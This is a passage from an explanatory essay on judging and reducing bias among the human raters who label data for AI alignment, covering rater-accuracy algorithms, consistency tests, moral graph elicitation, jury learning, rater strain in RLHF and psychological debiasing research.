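The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene turned this idea into an algorithm in 1979. Their example came from medicine. Several anaesthetists had graded the same patients' fitness for an operation, and nobody had a record of the correct grades. In outline, the algorithm has four steps:

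1. Take the most common answer to each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses, and estimate how often the rater gives each answer when a particular answer is true.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For yes-or-no questions, a rater who is right with probability *p*, whichever answer is true, gets a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This is about 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters who all give the opposite answer.

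The weights depend on the first guess at the key, which comes from the majority. If a researcher swapped "yes" and "no" throughout the estimated key and assumed that the raters were usually wrong, the key would fit their answers equally well. The algorithm normally settles on the version in which most raters are mostly right, which is reasonable for anaesthetists grading patients but less safe for questions on which most people may share a prejudice.

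#### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists studying an unfamiliar community have a similar problem. They cannot tell which of the people they interview know the local customs best without already knowing the customs themselves. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both the customs and each person's knowledge of them at once from a questionnaire.

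Their theory assumes that all the raters draw on a single set of correct answers, that their mistakes are independent, and that each rater is equally competent on every question. Each rater has a competence score *d*, the probability of knowing the answer. On a yes-or-no question, a rater who doesn't know the answer guesses and is right half the time, so the chance of a correct answer is *d* + (1 − *d*)/2, or (1 + *d*)/2.

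Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their scores are *d*₁ and *d*₂, they agree with probability

*m* = (1 + *d*₁)(1 + *d*₂)/4 + (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)/4 = (1 + *d*₁*d*₂)/2

which rearranges to

*d*₁*d*₂ = 2*m* − 1

The researcher can observe *m* by counting how often the two raters agree. Each pair of raters gives one equation, so three raters give three equations for three unknown scores.

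Suppose that A and B agree on 0.86 of the questions, A and C on 0.77, and B and C on 0.74. The products of their scores are then:

- A × B: 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72
- A × C: 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54
- B × C: 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48

Multiplying the first product by the second and dividing by the third cancels B's and C's scores and leaves A's score squared, which is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. A's score is therefore 0.9, which makes B's 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8 and C's 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6. From these scores the researcher can work out, without an answer key, that A is right 95% of the time, B 90% and C 80%.

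Romney, Weller and Batchelder reported good results with as few as four people on familiar subjects. They also tried the method on a general-knowledge quiz for which they had the answers, and the estimated scores closely followed the real ones. Because it needs so few people, the method is very attractive to a developer who has to sort raters quickly.

It gives wrong scores when raters share mistakes. Suppose A and B come to share some errors, perhaps because they read the same newspaper or took the same training course. They now agree on 0.90 of the questions, though neither has become more or less accurate, and C's agreement with each of them stays the same. The first product rises from 0.72 to 0.80, and the scores change:

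| Rater | Real accuracy | Score with independent errors | Score when A and B share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 90% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| C | 80% | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Out of 1,000 questions, A is wrong on 50 and B on 100. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 5 questions. An agreement rate of 0.90 means they are both wrong on 25. C is right on about 20 of those but is outvoted every time, which lowers C's score.

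With only three raters, a researcher couldn't detect the problem from the agreement rates, because three equations can be solved exactly. Four raters form six pairs but have only four scores, so the researcher can check whether one set of scores fits all six agreement rates. With larger groups, Romney, Weller and Batchelder looked for a single dominant pattern in the whole table of agreement. They found one when women in Guatemala said which diseases were contagious, but not when the women said which diseases called for "hot" or "cold" medicines. A researcher can therefore use the method to detect when a group has no single set of answers.

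No such warning appears if all the raters share the same mistake, such as underrating an unfamiliar kind of fraud. The estimated key will contain the error, and a new rater who understands the fraud will look incompetent.

This doesn't matter to an anthropologist, who wants to learn what the community believes. If a developer has the same aim, a high score identifies someone who knows the community's values well, but not someone who judges better than the community. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, this method would have given abolitionists some of its lowest scores.

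### Comparing raters with themselves

A developer can test raters without relying on the researchers' opinions or the majority's by checking whether each rater answers consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms and with PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their scores for the replies. They compared each person's scores on pairs of similar items and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

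By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

Some of these figures probably overstate how inconsistent people are. An appendix to the paper gives a much higher overall rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. This larger set seems to include pairs where people's messages match even when the chatbot's replies differ. If so, many of the differences in scores may be sensible, since good and bad replies to the same question deserve different scores. The median of 56.4% may also come from the larger set.

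The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Only three of its seven pairs were the same request in different words. The other four differed in ways that Ghafouri and colleagues thought should change the score. For example, one request asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asked about 14-to-16-year-olds. A rater who scored them 15 points apart could be judging well. In a stricter analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair strongly inconsistent only if equivalent requests were scored more than 30 points apart, or different ones more than 15 points apart in the wrong direction. They found that 78 of the 673 pairs (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent.

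Large gaps were most common on technical subjects. Among the three equivalent pairs, the rate was 24.2% for the requests about a nuclear reactor and 22.2% for those about software security, but only 5.0% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. The average score for the reactor request also fell by 15 points in the second wording, so some of the apparent carelessness of individuals was a shift that many raters shared.

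#### Different reasons for changing an answer

PRISM contains 44 pairs in which someone scored exactly the same reply to the same message twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues read through them and sorted them by probable cause:

- In 25 pairs, the content gave people no real basis for a preference. One rater gave a correct answer about geocaching, a treasure-hunting hobby, 89 points on one occasion and 15 on another.
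- In 14 pairs, the rater seemed to notice different considerations each time. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and then 54. It could pass for balanced or for evasive.
- Four pairs looked like misreading. One reply merely repeated the user's question, and the rater gave it 47 and 1.
- One pair looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

This sorting depends on the researchers' own reading. It also covers only pairs with a large gap, so it can't show how common empty answers are in general. But it shows why a simple filter is risky. The rater who wavered over the Kanye West reply may have been thinking harder than someone who gave it 70 points both times without reconsidering it.

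#### What happened after filtering

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues built their filter from something else. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores chosen at random

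A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across requests in general. A low ratio means the rater gives similar scores to requests on the same theme. Dividing by the rater's overall variance partly corrects for raters who use only a small part of the scale.

Treating requests alike is different from giving the same answer twice. A rater who gives 100 to everything that sounds dangerous and 0 to everything else will have a lower ratio than one who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a serious one, though the second rater may be the better judge.

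This could explain part of the 13-point gap in average harm scores between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Across all raters, inconsistency and average harm score correlated at −0.65, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistent raters are too permissive.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how the filter would affect verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and taking the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. They report in their main result that 18.6% of verdicts flipped. In their appendix, 17 requests flipped when only the consistent half of raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the inconsistent half voted. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 flips would be 11.3%, and the two counts together would be 18.7%. The published figure therefore looks like the sum of the two comparisons. If so, keeping only the consistent raters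 changed about one verdict in nine, which is still enough to matter for a safety system.

Ghafouri and colleagues found no trait that developers could use to recruit consistent raters instead of testing for consistency. They examined whether race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures predicted inconsistency among 97 raters. None had more than a small effect, though a sample this size can't rule out small effects.

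In the fitted model, themes accounted for about half of the variation that the traits left unexplained, while differences between raters accounted for only about a ninth. Some themes may confuse nearly everyone, and some may contain a wider mix of mild and serious requests. Either way, the results give little support for dividing people into consistent and inconsistent raters and dismissing the second group.

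#### What a repeat test can and cannot find

True repeats would be a cleaner test, and they cost little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't just remember their answers. On a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 bill.

The recommended minimum is 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but too few to distinguish between raters of similar consistency. A rater who is consistent on 70% of items in the long run could easily score 60% or 80% on a test of 20.

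Even a long consistency test would miss a rater's steady bias or steady misreading of the question. For example, a rater who gives every request 50 points would pass. The test would also count a rater as inconsistent for changing a verdict after thinking of a good objection.

Other methods can find some of these faults. Interviews can reveal how raters understand a word. Researchers can also look for questions that people from two groups answer differently even though they answer the rest of the questionnaire alike. This pattern suggests that the groups read those questions differently.

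Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves the trained model, and the gain might be small if the raters' errors are mostly noise.

### Asking participants which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, instead admit a cross-section of the public and rank the values people express rather than the people themselves. They hope that this method, moral graph elicitation, will identify good judgement without anyone having to decide in advance who has it.

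They tried the method on 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three messages to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asking what to do, a parent asking how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or someone asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The process took a median of 15 minutes and had three stages.

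In an interview, a chatbot built on GPT-4 asked participants what the answer to the message should take into account. If someone replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then listed these things on a "values card". In a short talk on the method, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord (2024) uses honesty to explain why a single word is not enough. One person who tries to be honest attends to whether a statement feels right, another to whether listeners might take it too strongly, and another to whether the evidence supports it. These go on three different cards. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

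GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of them and said whether the person in each had become wiser. In a given situation, Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters.

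If most participants thought that moving from one value to another made the person wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by their links. A value scores well if many arrows point to it, especially from other values that score well. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D benefits from both judgements, which it would not in a simple count of votes.

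Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, 70.3% learned something about other people's values and 75.2% gained respect for the other participants. Their abstract adds that 89% thought the final graph was fair, but participants were asked only whether their own value had ended up in a fair position, when shown it with one neighbour that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise.

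Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 interviews in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often was "informed autonomy". As more judgements came in, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. PageRank may therefore give weight to experience that a majority vote would miss. However, this evidence comes from a single value that appeared in only 22% of the 60 interviews, and the other participants put something else first.

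A greater weakness is the reliance on GPT-4, which conducts the interviews, writes the cards, chooses which values to compare and writes the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed it to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been approving a well-told story. Reversing some of the stories would test this. If readers also thought that people became wiser when they moved from the new value back to the old one, the arrows would mean little. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias from the model and say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people.

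The choice of pairs can also affect a value's rank. Eighty-five values form 3,570 possible pairs, and the graph has arrows for fewer than 3% of them. A value might rank low because participants rejected it or because GPT-4 rarely matched it with a weaker one.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper that restates the method, credits it with filtering out ideological slogans. In the trial, people who began with slogans were as likely as others to say that their values and votes expressed what they cared about. This shows that they were satisfied, but not whether the chatbot that interviewed them uncovered a deeper value or talked them into a milder one.

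The approval figures also don't measure whether the top-ranked values are wise, because people can be happy with a process that reaches a poor answer. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph when they published these results, so they could not say whether users would prefer such a model.

### Whom the filters remove

Moral graph elicitation leaves out the comparisons that participants can't agree on, about 4% of the total. Filtering raters excludes people instead, and there is good evidence that disagreement among raters correlates with their backgrounds and beliefs.

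In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues asked people in the United States how toxic online posts were, and measured their political and racial attitudes. Conservatives and people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people. People who had experienced harassment, young adults and LGBTQ people were each more likely to call a random comment toxic.

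A filter based on agreement treats such differences as errors. Suppose 70 raters share one background and 30 share another, and everyone reports their honest view 95% of the time. They judge 100 requests, and the two groups hold the same view on 80 of them and opposite views on the other 20. A typical rater from the larger group will match the majority on 95 requests. A typical rater from the smaller group will match it on 77: 76 of the 80 shared cases, and one of the other 20 by mistake. A rule that requires 80% agreement removes most of the smaller group and almost none of the larger one, though both are equally careful.

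Recruitment determines which group is larger. Lodoen and Orchard report that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, while Anthropic's were largely white. The same person might pass an agreement test at one company and fail it at the other.

A repeat test would treat the two invented groups alike, since their members are equally likely to give the same answer twice. In PluriHarms, too, raters' backgrounds hardly predicted their inconsistency. Consistency tests may therefore be less likely than agreement tests to exclude a whole group, although the filter in that study still favoured stricter raters.

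A developer might well want to exclude raters whose racist beliefs make them overlook abuse. Excluding them is a moral decision about whose judgement should count, and filtering raters by an agreement score hides that decision. If most raters held racist beliefs, the same filter would exclude the people who objected.

Gordon and colleagues designed *Jury Learning* (2022) to make this decision explicit. They train a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a new comment, using the rater's past answers and background. The developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people, half of them women and a third of them Black. The system fills the seats with raters who fit the description, predicts each juror's verdict and combines the verdicts. It can also show how the jurors split and how a different jury would have decided.

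The mix of raters can determine the verdict. Suppose that 80% of the people whom a comment targets would call it toxic, but only 20% of everyone else would. If the targeted group makes up a tenth of the raters, about 26% of all raters will call the comment toxic, and under majority vote it stays up. On a jury with seven members of the targeted group and five others, the expected share is 55%, and the comment is removed. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to compose juries, they chose diverse ones, which changed 14% of the verdicts.

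Jury learning leaves the developer to justify the jury's composition, and a developer who wants a particular verdict can choose jurors likely to reach it. But other people can see the choice and object to it, which is much harder when an agreement filter has removed the dissenters before the votes are counted.

It also needs each person's opinions to be steady enough to predict. Ghafouri and colleagues make this objection to all attempts to model raters individually. A juror who scores the same reply 87 on one day and 54 on another may have no settled view for the model to learn, but the system would still produce a verdict for that juror.

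## Conditions that reduce raters' bias

Instead of filtering raters, a developer can change their circumstances, for example by giving them rest, training them, making them explain their verdicts or letting them talk to one another. Psychologists have tested most of these remedies, though mainly on questions with known answers.

### Three outcomes that look alike

When a remedy seems to work, any of three things may have happened. Suppose a request deserves a harm score of 60, but raters give it widely scattered scores that average 40.

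| Outcome | Example of a result | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Less bias | The average rises from 40 to 55 | Compare it with an answer key, or check whether irrelevant details now affect the scores less |
| More agreement | The average stays at 40 but the scores bunch together | Measure the spread of the scores |
| A shift towards the experimenter's view | The average rises to 80, which is the trainer's own opinion | Have someone with the opposite opinion give the same training, and see whether raters move the other way |

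When raters' average rating rises after training, a developer without an answer key cannot tell whether their bias has fallen or they have picked up the trainer's opinion. The best available evidence is a change in how raters respond to something that should not matter. If the order of two trolley cases affects trained raters less than untrained ones, the training has reduced a bias, whichever verdict is right.

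Raters can agree more without being less biased, though advice to developers often treats agreement as a sign of less bias. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024), a short review of raters' cognitive biases, recommends varied raters, clear guidelines, training, and "calibration discussions" that align raters' interpretations. It also recommends using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, to find where raters still differ. Calibration would very likely raise kappa, but it would reduce bias only if the shared interpretation were sounder than the ones it replaced. The review includes no experiment that tests whether calibration reduces bias.

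### Time and fatigue

Giving raters more time may do little to reduce their bias on short moral cases. Raters in PluriHarms had less than half a minute per request on average, and more time should help if quick intuitions mislead people and slower thought corrects them. But when Schwitzgebel and Cushman got people to spend about twice as long on their first case, the effects of order and wording did not shrink. In *The Intuitive Greater Good*, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) had people answer moral dilemmas twice, first against a deadline while memorising a pattern, then at leisure. Most of those who ended up willing to sacrifice one person to save several had given the same answer under pressure.

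These dilemmas state all the relevant facts in a few lines, so people with more time have nothing to look up. Time probably matters more to a rater who needs to find out what a chemical is used for or whether a medical claim is true.

Fatigue could bias judgements if tired people fall back on whichever answer feels safest. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings, which involve real decisions with a large element of value judgement. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings and found that the share in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session, then returned to about 65% after a food break. But the cases were not randomly assigned to time slots. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often, tended to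 come last before a break. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to the effect of fatigue alone.

Shuffling the requests separately for each rater, as PluriHarms did, only partly corrects for scores that drift during a session. Suppose scores in the second half of a session run 10 points too high. About half the raters will see each request in the second half, so its average rises by about 5 points. The ranking of the requests is unaffected, but some requests just below a cut-off of 50 will count as harmful. A developer could measure the drift by repeating some early requests near the end of the session, and shorten the sessions if scores move in a consistent direction.

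### How working conditions could reach the model

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* discusses longer-lasting strain. Some data workers read accounts of abuse, violence and self-harm under tight quotas and with little support. The paper suggests that these workers may come to prefer replies that offer comfort immediately and at length over replies that move on to advice. The strain could carry over from other jobs, such as labelling harmful content, or build up while they compare replies that chatbots gave to people in distress.

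The proposed path from the rater to the finished model has three steps:

1. **The ratings shift.** Let *f* be the share of ratings made under strain, and *δ* the amount by which strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting reply. The overall probability rises by *f* × *δ*. With *f* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.15, it goes from 50% to 53%.

2. **The reward model learns the shift.** In the usual model of paired comparisons, the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. At 50% the difference is zero. At 53% it is ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 in favour of comfort.

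3. **Training amplifies it.** RLHF includes a penalty, of strength *λ*, for moving too far from the original language model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by *e* to the power 0.12/*λ*. If *λ* were 0.1, the odds would rise by a factor of about 3.3, and two replies that had been equally likely would become 77% and 23% likely.

Hiring more raters from the same workforce would not help, because the shift is a bias and survives averaging. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If raters work in groups of *n*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the judgements of people in the same group, a developer should divide the number of raters by

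1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*

to find how many independent raters they are worth. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters are worth about 48. Agreement checks would miss the problem too. A developer who tests the reward model on ratings held back from training would be comparing it with people under the same strain.

Nobody has yet measured this effect. The values of *f*, *δ* and *ρ* are illustrative, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, with little from comparing chatbot replies. The most direct test would track whether individual raters' preference for comforting replies grows with exposure to distressing material. This would require the companies' unpublished records and would have to rule out changes in the mix of tasks.

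The paper proposes an audit that outsiders could run on finished models. The auditor would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline cases where a model might refuse or give support. The auditor would collect at least five replies to each prompt and measure features such as how early the reply offers comfort and how it balances comfort against practical help. Warmth should be concentrated in replies to the distressing prompts if strained raters have shaped the model, but should appear across all the prompts if the company simply trained the model to be warm.

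A positive result would still have other explanations, since a company might deliberately make its model more comforting to people in distress. The planned pilot covers three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, and can only show whether the measurements work.

Measuring a shift in the strained raters' judgements would not show whether they judge worse. Someone who has read hundreds of accounts of abuse may have learned what a frightened person needs to hear first, which Rawls would call sympathetic knowledge. To find out, researchers could give the raters a proper rest and then show them their earlier choices. If the raters now rejected those choices, the strain had made them depart from their considered judgement.

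### Debiasing training

Rest can restore raters' attention but does not teach them anything. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (2024) describes one group of remedies as changing people's ability or motivation to deal with biasing information. Training aims to improve ability, usually by naming a bias, showing which way it pushes judgement, and having people practise resisting it.

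Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested two ways of doing this, a 30-minute video and a computer game of about an hour. The video explained three biases, acted out examples and suggested remedies. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out the biases. After each level they learned how biased their own choices had been, then practised on new problems. The first experiment covered three biases:

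- Confirmation bias is seeking or interpreting evidence so that it supports what one already believes.
- The fundamental attribution error is explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better.
- The bias blind spot is thinking oneself less biased than one's peers.

Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the game or the video, and 243 people completed the laboratory session. They took a bias test before training, immediately afterwards and two months later. On a combined measure, players' bias was 1.68 standard deviations lower immediately after training than before it, and 1.11 lower two months later. The corresponding reductions for the video were 0.69 and 0.66. A second experiment on three other biases also found large reductions, which lasted three months.

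The game reduced the biases more than the video did, but the video was better at teaching people to recognise the biases and tell them apart. On a 100-point test of this knowledge, viewers' scores rose from about 35 to 69 and players' from about 36 to 59. A developer who checked its training with a quiz on the names of biases would therefore have chosen the video, even though it was less effective at reducing them.

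Neither experiment included an untrained group, so some of the improvement might have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. The evidence that the first game worked better than the first video is stronger, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. The game may have worked better because it included practice and personal feedback.

#### Outside the laboratory

People often behave better when they know they are being tested for bias, so Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, hid the connection between the training and the test. Business students in Paris played the training game in a voluntary session. In a separate course, they received an unannounced case about a racing team deciding whether to compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle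 Challenger. The graph of past failures alone showed no clear link with temperature, but comparing it with the graph of races without failures showed that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8% of the 182 students who had already played the training game still made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. The difference of 13.4 percentage points is about one better decision for every seven or eight people trained. The printed abstract gives the relative reduction as 29%, but the two percentages imply 19%, which is the figure in the online abstract.

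The students picked their own training slots, so more careful people may have signed up earlier. Trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the game might have caused that. To reduce the problem, Sellier and colleagues also compared only the 94 students who had played within three days before or after the case. The gap was larger in this group, at 48.0% against 72.7%, which makes it less likely that differences between early and late sign-ups explain the result.

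*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a systematic review, raises a different concern, that the students may have learned only to look for evidence against a hypothesis, which the case happened to reward. This would still help a rater who has to check claims, but it would not mean that the students' judgement had improved in general.

Training can help experienced people too. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a 40-minute session to more than half of one European country's national risk analysts and to a group of master's students. This time they used the racing case as a teaching exercise. Confirmation bias fell in both groups, both on questions about national risks and on other questions, though there was again no untrained group for comparison. Participants' ratings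 of how biased they were compared with others did not correlate with the confirmation bias they showed, so asking recruits whether they are biased is unlikely to identify those who need training.

The average benefit across many studies is smaller. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies that compared how often people committed biases, training reduced bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical trained student would be less biased than about 60% of untrained ones. Every study had an unclear or high risk of methodological error, and the benefits may not carry over outside the classroom.

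Longer courses may do better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop et al., 2026) reports a field experiment in which a college class reduced some biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the effects lasted at least 16 months after the class ended. But a college course is hard to give to thousands of temporary workers. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a much shorter online exercise in which people answer three questions that illustrate common biases, get feedback and write down what they have learned. The exercise improved their scores on a reasoning test, and a rating platform could run something similar before each job.

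All of these studies used problems where one answer was better by the standards of fact, logic or statistics. Attribution error comes closest to a value judgement, because people blame someone less if they think the situation forced that person to act. Training raters to look for situational causes could change their moral verdicts by correcting a factual belief, but it would not teach them how much blame someone deserves once the facts are known. A cheap experiment could extend this research to values by training a random half of the raters and testing whether the order of moral cases then affects them less than it affects the untrained half.

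### Considering the opposite

Much of this training teaches people to ask what would make their current answer wrong. *Considering the Opposite* (1984), by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, reports the standard experiment on this habit. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it does not.

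In an experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, people given no special instructions rated the study that supported their own view as better conducted, and became more convinced of that view. Telling another group to be as fair and unbiased as possible made little difference. The researchers told a third group to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study's methods the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This largely removed both the bias in the ratings and the shift towards more extreme views.

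The "be fair" group helps show whether considering the opposite made people less biased or whether they only wanted to please the experimenter. Telling people to be unbiased makes the experimenter's hopes at least as obvious as telling them to consider the opposite. If people had merely been trying to give the desired answer, both instructions should have worked.

The experiment concerned capital punishment, an issue of value, but the participants' main task was to assess the quality of evidence. Nobody can say what attitude they should have ended up with. The result shows that people can learn to apply the same standards to evidence on both sides, which is what a rater needs to do when judging a debate between two AI systems.

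Asking raters for objections can also backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the feeling that an outcome was predictable all along. People who listed ten ways events could have turned out differently became more biased, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the outcome had been inevitable. Asking a rater for one or two strong objections is probably safer than asking for a long list.

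### Accountability

Training and instructions help only if raters make the effort to use them. One way to increase effort is to tell raters that they will have to justify their verdicts. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that people think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that

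- has views they do not know
- cares about accuracy
- cares about how they reached the decision more than about which decision they reached
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Having to justify an opinion can affect people differently depending on whether they know their audience's views. In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock asked people for their opinions on three controversial political issues. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they didn't know. People with a liberal or conservative audience moved towards that person's views. Those who didn't know their audience's views weighed more considerations on each side. Since the issues were partly about values, this is some of the most relevant evidence for rating work.

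People who learn only after committing to an answer that they must explain it tend to spend the extra effort defending it. Accountability can also make a bias worse when the biased answer seems easier to defend. In another experiment, people predicted a student's grades from a description padded with irrelevant details. The details made people rely less on the one fact that mattered, and this effect was stronger when they expected to justify their predictions. They seem to have felt obliged to use everything they had been told. Morewedge and colleagues cite Lerner and Tetlock's review for a similar warning that incentives can increase bias in people who don't know how to correct it.

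Ordinary rating work comes close to the worst arrangement for reducing bias. A platform that pays or keeps raters according to how well they match the company's reference answers makes them accountable for outcomes to an audience whose views they can learn from the feedback. Tetlock's experiment suggests that raters will move towards those views, so their agreement with the company will rise even if their bias stays the same. It would be better for raters to explain a random sample of their verdicts to a reviewer who grades their reasoning and has not revealed an opinion. Reviewers' grades could still reflect their own values, so it would help to have reviewers who disagree with one another.

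### Judging from behind a veil of ignorance

Some bias comes from knowing who stands to gain. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed that people choose principles for a society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will occupy in it, so they can't favour themselves. Raters can similarly imagine that they don't know which person they will be in the case they are judging.

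In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested this in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In one, people considered a footbridge version of the Push case, in which one person could be sacrificed to save five. The veil group first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people and said what they would want to happen. Then they and a comparison group judged the ordinary case, and the veil group was more likely to accept the sacrifice. Huang, Greene and Bazerman found similar effects in other dilemmas, including ones about self-driving cars and a choice between charities with real money at stake.

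Behind the veil, participants imagine an equal chance of being any of the six people, so their probability of survival is 5/6 if the push goes ahead and 1/6 if it does not. Almost anyone would prefer the push. But this exercise was unlikely to reduce self-interest much, because in the ordinary case the participants were outside observers with nothing to gain. Instead, it changed how they looked at the problem. A critic who believes it is wrong to use a person as a means would object that the veil hides the most important fact, who does what to whom, and so moves participants towards a particular moral theory. A supporter would reply that the calculation already includes the sixth person's fear of being pushed. The experiment can't show who is right, so it is unclear whether participants became less biased or shifted towards the experimenters' way of thinking.

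Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) applied the veil to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. In one version, they played a wood-gathering game in which some players had much richer land than others. The assistant could either raise the group's total by helping players already doing well or give priority to the worst off. Only some participants knew their own position before choosing.

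Participants behind the veil more often chose to help the worst off, and more of them explained the choice in terms of fairness. Their attitudes to risk and their politics did not adequately explain their choices. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have paid them more, which is unusually good evidence that the choice was a considered judgement.

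Huang, Greene and Bazerman's participants chose the greatest total benefit, whereas many of Weidinger's gave up some of the total to help the poorest. The economist John Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about the same choice. Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would pick whatever gives the highest average, while Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect the worst-off position. Suppose an assistant can give 8 extra units to the richest of four players or 5 to the poorest. Someone with an equal chance of being each player would gain 2 units on average from the first option and 1.25 from the second. Harsanyi would therefore help the richest, unless each unit were worth sufficiently more to the poorest, and Rawls would help the poorest.

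The two results are compatible, since dying is equally bad for everyone in the footbridge case. But they show that even impartial people have to decide how to weigh a large gain for some against a smaller gain for those who have least. A developer who uses a veil of ignorance should expect raters' answers to be less self-serving, but should describe the odds and the stakes in more than one way before relying on those answers.

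### Judging alone, then together

All these remedies work on one rater at a time. Discussion among raters can supply facts and objections that none of them had thought of alone. It can also make their errors depend on one another, which removes the advantage of having many raters.

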